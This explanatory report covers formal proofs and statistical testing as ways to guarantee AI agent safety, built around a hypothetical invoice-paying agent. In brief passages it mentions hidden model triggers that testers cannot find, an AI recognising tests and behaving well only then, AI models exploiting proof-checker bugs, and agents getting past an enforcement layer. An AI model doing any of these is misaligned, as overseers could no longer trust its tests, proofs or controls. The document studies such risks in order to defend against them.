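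Frequent false alarms can undo the protection. If the invoice company's layer wrongly blocked 4.7% of 200,000 invoices, clerks would review 9,400 legitimate payments a year. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports from field tests that developers switch protections off entirely when policies are too narrow. But simple checks sometimes make agents more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking a forbidden action could raise the success rate, because the action would have silently corrupted records that the agent needed later. Similarly, blocking an accidental duplicate payment would save the company from having to recover the money to correct its accounts.

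### What proof has cost

For most software, proof has taken too much work to be practical. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Its developers proved that the code matches its specification. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), this also rules out crashes and undefined behaviour. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of code and the full proof has about 200,000, or 23 for each line of code. When the team added one feature, redoing the proofs took about a person-year. A study of seL4 and other large projects suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as long would need a proof four times as long. This is a strong reason to keep an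 enforcement layer small.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested the method in its HACMS programme in the 2010s. Engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave a team of professional attackers control of a less critical part of its software. The attackers could not reach the flight controls. The whole helicopter was far too complex to verify, but a verified kernel could separate its critical parts from the rest, much as an enforcement layer separates a bank connection from a language model.

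AI has since made proofs much easier to write. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* described a theorem from the seL4 project that two reasoning models had failed to prove after about a minute of reasoning. By October, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), an average of almost 1.5 million per library. The two projects are not directly comparable, because seL4 was proved to match a full specification and security properties are a narrower target.

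In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, 85 times as many as seL4's. A small program called a kernel checks every step, so nobody has to read the whole proof, which is too long for any person to read. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under half an hour. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result.

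Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one do so unprompted. In response, he wrote a checker that comes with its own formal proof, and it was one of several that accepted the Riemann proof.

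Reducing the work of proof matters most to a company when it changes its agent, such as by adding a tool or editing a rule. The old theorem may then no longer apply, and a person-year of work for each change would be impractical. An AI that can redo the proof overnight makes it realistic to keep the theorem up to date.

The effort needed to decide what to prove has not fallen as far. The Lean and Mathlib communities could check that Alpöge had proved the right statement because experts had already written the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and examined it carefully. No such agreed statement exists for a company's payment policy. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the invoice policy supports their argument. Its amount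 rule compares two numbers and does not mention currency. If a purchase order is for 12,000 yen and the agent asks to pay 12,000 dollars, the payment satisfies the rule, and any sound proof checker will accept the theorem. Someone has to notice the omission by comparing the rules with how the company buys things. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule can be deterministic and still be wrong, and recommends trying policies on scenarios that other people have written.

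## Proving that an agent's effects on the world are safe

The proofs about the invoice agent cover its payments, but not whether the goods on an invoice reached the warehouse. A proof that they did would need a world model that includes deliveries, suppliers and clerks.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs of this kind for AI systems in general, including future systems more capable than people. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Several of them had already made similar proposals separately.

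### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The framework has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. In its strong form, the target is:

for every world *w* in *M*, P<sub>*w*</sub>(the system violates *S*) ≤ *ε*

Here *M* is the set of worlds that the model allows, *S* is the specification, and *ε* is the highest acceptable probability of a violation over a stated period. In a traditional proof that nothing can go wrong, *ε* is zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that approaches the true bound as the computer runs longer.

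The model allows a set of worlds because some quantities have no reliable probability. Suppose the company knows only that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of its invoices are for goods that never arrived. (These figures are invented.) Its software pays only when the warehouse has recorded a delivery, and the warehouse wrongly records one for at most 1 in 100 of the missing orders. The guarantee has to hold in the worst of these worlds, where the rate of payments for missing goods is

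1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000, or two a year on 200,000 invoices.

The arithmetic is certain, but both inputs come from the company's records. If a warehouse clerk is working with a dishonest supplier, the 1 in 100 is wrong and so is the bound.

Errors in the world model add up over time. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most *δ* at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps. The system then meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − *δ*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *δ* is 1 in 100,000 per invoice, this lower bound is only 14% over a year of 200,000 invoices. To raise it to 99%, the company would need a model whose probability of error is at most about 1 in 20 million per invoice. The real probability of meeting the specification may be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause harm, but the proof would not show that.

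The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A learned causal model that people test against scientific models or audit in full | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
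| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or plain language that an AI interprets | Handwritten rules for limited properties, or logic that relies on neural networks or AI-written parts | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety, or a full encoding of what people want |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or sets of tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran forever | A known limit on what the search has missed, a sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

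Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another. For example, if nobody can inspect a simulator, even a flawless proof about it does not show that the agent is safe in the real world. Developers can still mix levels within a system, such as by modelling its sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

### A robot that must stop before the wall

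To illustrate the framework, suppose an AI agent drives a robot around the company's warehouse, and the specification is that the robot never hits a wall. Let *d* be the distance to the wall ahead and *v* the robot's speed towards it.

The condition that *d* is above zero does not work as an invariant. A robot 10 centimetres from the wall at 2 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Engineers instead look for a barrier certificate, a function *B* of the robot's position and speed that meets three conditions:

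1. *B* is zero or less in every starting state.
2. *B* is above zero in every unsafe state.
3. While the controller is running, *B* never rises above zero in any world that the model allows.

The robot then cannot reach an unsafe state, because *B* would have to rise above zero on the way.

Suppose the brakes always slow the robot by at least *b* metres per second every second. It can stop within *v*²/(2*b*) metres, so a natural choice is

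*B* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *d*,

the stopping distance minus the distance left. Ordinary software lets the agent drive as it likes while *B* is below zero and applies the brakes fully when *B* reaches zero. The robot starts at rest, away from the wall, so *B* starts below zero. If the robot had gone into the wall, *d* would be negative and *B* would be positive. That leaves the third condition. If the brakes slow the robot at a rate *a*, which is at least *b*, then *B* changes at the rate

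*v* × (1 − *a*/*b*),

which is zero or negative. *B* therefore cannot rise above zero, and the robot stops in time.

With a braking rate of *b* = 1, a robot moving at 2 metres per second starts to brake 2 metres from the wall. The proof covers any floor on which the brakes achieve at least that rate. If spilled oil halves the rate, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. The theorem is still true, because it doesn't cover the oily floor. The model also assumes that the software reacts instantly. If the software checks only ten times a second, the robot can travel another 20 centimetres before it brakes, so the barrier needs a margin.

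Like the proof about the enforcement layer, this one holds even if an attacker controls the agent. But it covers only walls. A person who steps out from behind a shelf makes *d* drop suddenly, which this model rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list everything a person might do, such as walking in any direction at up to a certain speed, instead of trying to predict what each person will do. The verifier must then show that the robot is safe in every case. The longer the list, the more slowly the robot will have to move.

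For more complicated machines, engineers may be unable to find *B* by hand. They can instead train a neural network to serve as the certificate, then prove that it meets the conditions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verification tools that includes problems of this type. The tools must check, for every state, that the certificate respects the safety limits and that the system never leaves the region the certificate marks as safe. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates correct and finding errors in the other six. The systems were small, each with a state described by two to six quantities.

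### The argument that testing is not enough

Proofs like these take a lot of work, so their advocates must explain why developers should not rely on testing alone. Dalrymple and colleagues want testing to continue but doubt that it can give enough confidence in a highly capable system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also hide a trigger in a model so that testers could not find it without breaking strong cryptography.

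Conditions also change after a test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble has probably earned some trust on those roads. But if other drivers learn that it always gives way, they may start cutting in front of it, and the old record will no longer apply. A capable AI system might also recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts. To build a world model, developers must state which changes their guarantee covers. The model doesn't prevent other changes, but developers can watch for them while the system runs.

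About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit better theory for the later drop to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory but weaker evidence for the value of proof, because bridge engineers combine calculations with tested materials and generous safety margins, and they accept a failure rate above zero.

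In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, they reason, if no proof exists that a system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, which a powerful hostile AI may well find.

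The reasoning works for a system that the axioms describe completely. A system may be safe even if nobody has found a proof, since the shortest proof may be too long to find. Even when a system has been proved safe, an attacker can exploit something the axioms omit, as the agents that got past the first version of Tether did. Proof removes one large class of weaknesses, leaving the attacker to look for mistakes in the description of the system.

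### Proving properties of the neural network itself

The robot's guarantee comes from simple software around the agent. A more direct approach would be to prove something about the neural network inside it. Such a network is a function *f* that turns input numbers into output numbers, and the statement to prove has the form

for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has the property *ψ*.

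*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. For an image classifier, *X* might be the set of images that differ from a certain photograph of a cat by at most one brightness level per pixel, and *ψ* the requirement that the network label them all "cat".

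*X* contains far too many images to test individually, so verifiers calculate limits on the output for all of them together. The simplest method passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Suppose two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two results. The output is 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, which lies between −2 and 2. The simple method calculates that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, but it treats them as unrelated, so it gives the output a range of −4 to 4. It therefore cannot show whether the output stays below 3. Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs, which gives the exact range here.

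When the limits are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, such as whether a given neuron is active or inactive, and calculate new limits for each. Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 50 neurons could produce more than a million billion. Verification is NP-complete even for networks built from the simplest common type of neuron, so no known method is fast on all of them. Memory is also a constraint. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs takes up about 4 gigabytes before verification begins.

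The tool that won the 2026 competition had these results on four of its benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate is valid in every state | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for a given range of flight conditions | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most one level | 123 proved, 77 undecided |
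| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if selected pixels change | 18 proved |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's transformers were deliberately shallow and narrow, and labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark is poor at exposing a faulty verifier. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers, although Ladner and colleagues cite new work on verifying GPT-type models.

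Verifiers can't always prove that a network's correct answers are robust, even when the network was trained to be easy to verify. One such network labelled 84% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove its answer both correct and robust for only 66%.

Verification also has to cover the computer's arithmetic, because computers round numbers and a proof about exact numbers may not hold after rounding. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs for small networks whose weights a language model wrote from a description of the task. Of 15 networks, 12 were proved exactly correct on every input in a stated range, with rounding included. One of them checks 16-digit card numbers, and its proof covers all 10<sup>16</sup> possibilities. However, the guarantees depend on 32-bit arithmetic. A network that measures distances in a maze is correct for up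 to 1.39 million steps with 32-bit numbers but goes wrong after 684 steps with the 16-bit numbers that AI hardware often uses.

Each of those 12 tasks has a precise right answer, but no one has a similar definition of "causes no harm" that applies to a network's weights. The weights determine which text the model produces, and the same text can be harmless or harmful depending on circumstances outside the network. When the invoice agent's model outputs an instruction to pay order 4471, the payment is correct if the goods arrived and a loss if they did not. The input set is also hard to define, because "every email that a fraudster might write" is not a simple mathematical set like the images that differ by one brightness level.

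Some narrower properties would make sense, such as never requesting a payment to an unregistered account. But the enforcement layer already guarantees that such a payment will not go through, and the proof of that is much shorter. Verifying the network itself is most useful where software cannot easily check the output, such as when the network must recognise a stop sign in a camera image. Even then, a proof about small changes to one photograph does not cover a sign half hidden by a branch.

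### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to start a proof from. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the best physical theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that a specification could require the AI system to stay within those domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to present AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is unconvinced, partly because a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

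A revision of physics would probably matter less than the difficulty of applying known physics. Relativity, for example, has no practical effect on a warehouse robot's stopping distance. But engineers measure a floor's grip rather than calculate it from the equations for its atoms. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that models derived from basic physics would need immense computation, and propose building them in layers, each approximating the one below. A few layers may be enough for a robot on a clean floor.

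A proof would need data about the present state of the world even if we knew the laws of nature perfectly. Whether a molecule poisons someone depends on that person's cells, and nobody can measure them all. The advocates acknowledge this problem too, and would infer the missing facts from observations and allow a cautious margin for error. This can work for the robot, because the company can measure its floors and assume a grip somewhat worse than the worst reading. But for a new drug, a margin wide enough to cover every patient's allergies and illnesses might rule out every useful dose.

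Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself show that accurate world models are possible. The first argument is strong, but the second is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

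The same difficulty exists in software. Suppose the invoice agent sends the bank a valid payment with an unusual character in the supplier's name, and an unknown bug in the bank's old system makes it pay twice. To rule this out, the company would need an accurate model of the bank's software, including bugs that nobody has found. Tegmark and Omohundro would relieve the company of much of this work by rebuilding important infrastructure so that each system is proved to withstand any input. The bank would then prove that its software never pays twice. This divides the problem into more manageable parts, but it helps only after the bank has replaced its old system.

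In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argues that some papers claim far too much for formal verification, though he likes it and wants it to be part of a range of safety methods. In his view, the Guaranteed Safe AI framework only moves the problem, because developers still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

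Hatfield-Dodds's main example is a proposal from Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for making DNA should not run without a proof of safety. He estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

A less ambitious version is achievable. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens among the tasks that need no complex specification. A company could list the known dangerous sequences and prove that its software blocks any order containing one. The proof would be about matching strings of letters, so it would need almost no biology. The software would not stop someone from ordering a new pathogen that isn't on the list, which the original proposal was meant to prevent.

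Hatfield-Dodds also expects provable systems to be uncompetitive. Some advocates want AI to write conventional software, with proofs, to replace neural networks. He doubts that such software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro argued the opposite in 2023. They believe that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that they have no special advantage once trained. They argued that other AI tools could extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which people could verify and run without losing performance.

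Nobody has done this for a large language model, so the disagreement remains open. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI might need human-level intelligence to explain its own knowledge as code, which could be too late. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, will provide another way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did the reverse, building networks from known rules, and they note that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule on its own. In the invoice example, software can already compare an account number with a register, but nobody has written a program that understands every supplier's emails, which is why the company uses a language model.

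### How ARIA's programme changed

Safeguarded AI, a programme of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is the largest test of these ideas that its own organisers have described. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, directed it at first. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

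The programme had planned to pay for a team to develop specialised AI that could use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the selection process just before applications closed. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected over the previous year, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. He had come to think it more likely than not that the programme would select no team.

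In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), programme director Nora Ammann explains that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for writing, storing and checking mathematical models and proofs. It also stopped relying on the gatekeeper plan, because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control centres.

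This change is weak evidence about whether proofs about the physical world are feasible. ARIA said it was starting with software because AI is making cyberattacks easier and because results come faster, not because it had tried and failed to verify a power grid. It still plans to work on energy, transport and medical devices later. However, a firewall is a much easier case than most of the examples in the 2024 paper, which included household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. A firewall's inputs are data packets, and engineers can define exactly which ones it should let through. Success with a firewall would show that AI can reduce the effort needed for proofs about critical software, but it would leave the harder question of how to model people and physical surroundings largely unanswered.

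Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds ways for people to examine these, such as software that looks for hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It supports research on who should decide what level of risk is acceptable, since a proof cannot settle that. The plan also includes checks while the system runs, to detect when observations no longer fit the model.

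The invoice company's assumptions would include the two rates in its bound on payments for missing goods. A better proof tool could check the multiplication and might show that a dishonest clerk would invalidate the result. The company would still have to count the warehouse's errors to find out whether it makes at most one in 100.

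## Measuring failure rates, including failures too rare to observe

A company can learn many numbers only by counting, such as the warehouse's error rate and how often the invoice agent pays a wrong account. The company has set a tolerable rate of 5 wrong payments per million invoices. It could run the agent on test invoices and count its mistakes. If it finds none, it still has to work out how high the true rate might be.

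### The limit from a clean test

Suppose every run has the same probability *p* of failing, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is then

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

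*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The value 3/*n* is called the 95% upper limit because, if the true failure rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 3 in 10,000. On 200,000 invoices a year, that leaves room for 60 wrong payments, and the company will accept only one. To bring the limit down to 5 in a million, it needs 3 ÷ 0.000005 = 600,000 clean runs, as many invoices as it handles in three years. If the agent fails during the test, the company needs more runs to reach the same limit:

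| Failures during the test | Runs needed for a limit of 5 in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |
| 2 | 1,260,000 |
| 3 | 1,550,000 |

The company has to choose the number of runs before it starts. If it extends the test whenever a failure would keep the agent from passing, a bad agent gets extra chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A good agent can also fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in a million is five times better than the target, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 600,000 runs without a failure. An agent that only just meets the target will almost always fail the test.

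Testing the parts separately still takes many invoices if the company waits for the model to make mistakes on its own. In the earlier example, the model proposed a wrong account for one invoice in 1,000, and the enforcement layer missed one in 200 of those. To show that the layer misses no more than one in 200, the company must see it block about 600 wrong proposals in a row. At one wrong proposal per 1,000 invoices, that takes 600,000 invoices. The company could plant wrong payments instead, but these may be easier to catch than the model's own mistakes. A proof helps more. If the company has proved that the layer blocks every payment to an account missing from the register, it can focus its tests on the remaining risks, such as false entries in the register.

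### What can make the limit wrong

The formula assumes that each run is a fresh draw from the work the agent will do. Suppose the company has only 100 different test invoices and runs each of them 100 times, for a total of 10,000 results. If the agent always misreads invoices with a certain layout, and none of the 100 has that layout, more repetitions will not reveal the error. The limit on the share of invoices that the agent always gets wrong is still 3/100, or 3%.

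Similar invoices cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats repeated answers to a prompt as independent trials but warns that shared server conditions may make them dependent. The calculated limits would then be too optimistic.

The company also needs a grader that reliably recognises wrong payments. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, and the test needs 1.2 million clean runs. The company may not know what share the grader catches. A language model used as a grader may misread the same invoices as the agent and approve the mistakes.

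Answer keys contain errors too. *τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers later found errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Removing those tasks raised the agents' accuracy considerably. A company that wants to detect 5 failures in a million needs an answer key with far fewer mistakes, or it will spend most of its time investigating correct payments.

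Finally, the test invoices have to resemble the live ones. In a hypothetical case, 2% of live invoices are scans of paper documents, the test contains no scans, and the agent pays the wrong account for one scan in 1,000. The scans alone would cause four wrong payments a year, even if the agent passed 600,000 tests on other invoices. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, warns that changing the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty or the judge can change how agents rank and whether one is deployed.

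### Running the same task several times

Repeating a task shows how consistently an agent performs it, though not how the agent handles new tasks. *τ-bench* introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep the one that works, but the invoice company needs pass^k because it cannot take back payments that went wrong.

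Suppose the agent tries a task eight times and succeeds six times. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight attempts, and both succeeded in 15 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. At least one succeeded in 27 of the 28, so pass@2 is 96%. In general, if *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the estimate of pass^k is

C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

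*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result from *τ-bench* in which OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61<sup>8</sup>). The model must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and erratic or incapable on others.

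This difference affects what the company should do. One agent might always fail on the same 10% of invoices, while another fails 10% of the time on every invoice. Both succeed on 90% of single attempts, but pass^8 is 90% for the first agent and 43% for the second. The company can send the first agent's difficult invoices to a clerk, if it can identify them. It can run the second agent twice on each invoice and send any disagreement to a clerk. Running the first agent twice would not catch its errors, because it would make the same mistake both times.

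Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on each of the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. An agent that succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2*s* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. It scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

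All the models had low consistency, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever they could. Hardware rounding and server load were enough to change the result. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Many models were also sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions, though they still performed well when the researchers made tools fail.

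The models' stated confidence has become more accurate on average. The company could use it to decide which invoices to send to a clerk, but only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Newer models have generally improved at this on the airline tasks but not on GAIA.

The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, but charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. That is relevant to an agent that pays invoices, but the test was too small to show whether a model is good enough for the job. Even if all 130 results (five runs of 26 tasks) were independent and free of violations, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 2.3%, or 4,600 invoices a year.

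Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A company that counts every failure equally could therefore prefer an agent that makes one $100,000 mistake to one that makes ten late payments.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

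Aircraft designers have faced a much harder version of the sample-size problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

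Fixing bugs during the test does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them brings less benefit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a military-style command and control system in which almost 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers must run the repaired program for a new period without failure before they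 can trust it.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in a test. The invoice agent is such a system. If one run takes two minutes, 100 copies can process 600,000 test invoices in just over eight days. But checking the results at two minutes each would take a clerk 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The company would have to automate most of the checking and show that the checker is reliable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the same point about their earlier work. They say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubts now concern the test equipment and the checking of answers.

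Their 1993 argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose the observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After a failure-free period *t*<sub>0</sub>, the probability of running for a further period *t* without failure is

*t*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Similarly, an agent that has processed 10,000 invoices without a wrong payment has a 5% chance of getting through the next 200,000 without one. After 600,000 clean invoices, the chance is 75%. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Such knowledge can justify more confidence, but only if it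 is very strong. An observer who concludes from 1,000 clean hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million must have believed before the test that the chance was close to even.

Experience with similar systems is one source of prior belief. If a development team has met its target on all of its last *n* projects, and the observer began with no opinion about the team, the chance that it will succeed on the next is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave about an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. For an agent, the comparison is even harder if the developer has just replaced the model.

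Proofs can contribute more, although Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof may contain errors and covers only a formal description of the system. By 2011 they were emphasising that proofs and bug removal are evidence that software is perfect, rather than that it fails at some low rate. Suppose a proof and a careful review make the company 95% confident that the layer's account rule contains no mistake. The chance that the layer never lets an unregistered account through is then at least 95%, whether it handles a thousand invoices or a billion. A test with no failures cannot support that claim, because it cannot rule out a tiny failure rate that would eventually produce a failure. The weak point is the 95%, which is a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

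People often cite their 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In 2011 they replied that they never set one, and that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They do recommend designing systems so that no single piece of complex software has to be extremely reliable. For example, British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let engineers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to have a separate safety mechanism. The invoice company could follow the same principle by having a clerk approve every payment above $50,000.

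### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

A test run without failures is weak evidence partly because it does not distinguish an invoice that the agent would never get wrong from one that it would get wrong one time in 100. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to recover this information by estimating, for each query, the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

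The method has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred queries of the kind the model will receive in use, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate *S*(*ψ*), the share of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.
4. Extend the line to the point where *S* = 1/*n*. This gives the score to expect from the riskiest of *n* queries, which converts back into a probability.

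The double logarithm makes the line roughly straight. Its justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century.

In practice, the power of ten in the worst query's risk shrinks by about the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 invoices has a failure probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast continues the pattern:

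| Number of invoices | Failure probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test (invented) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test (invented) |
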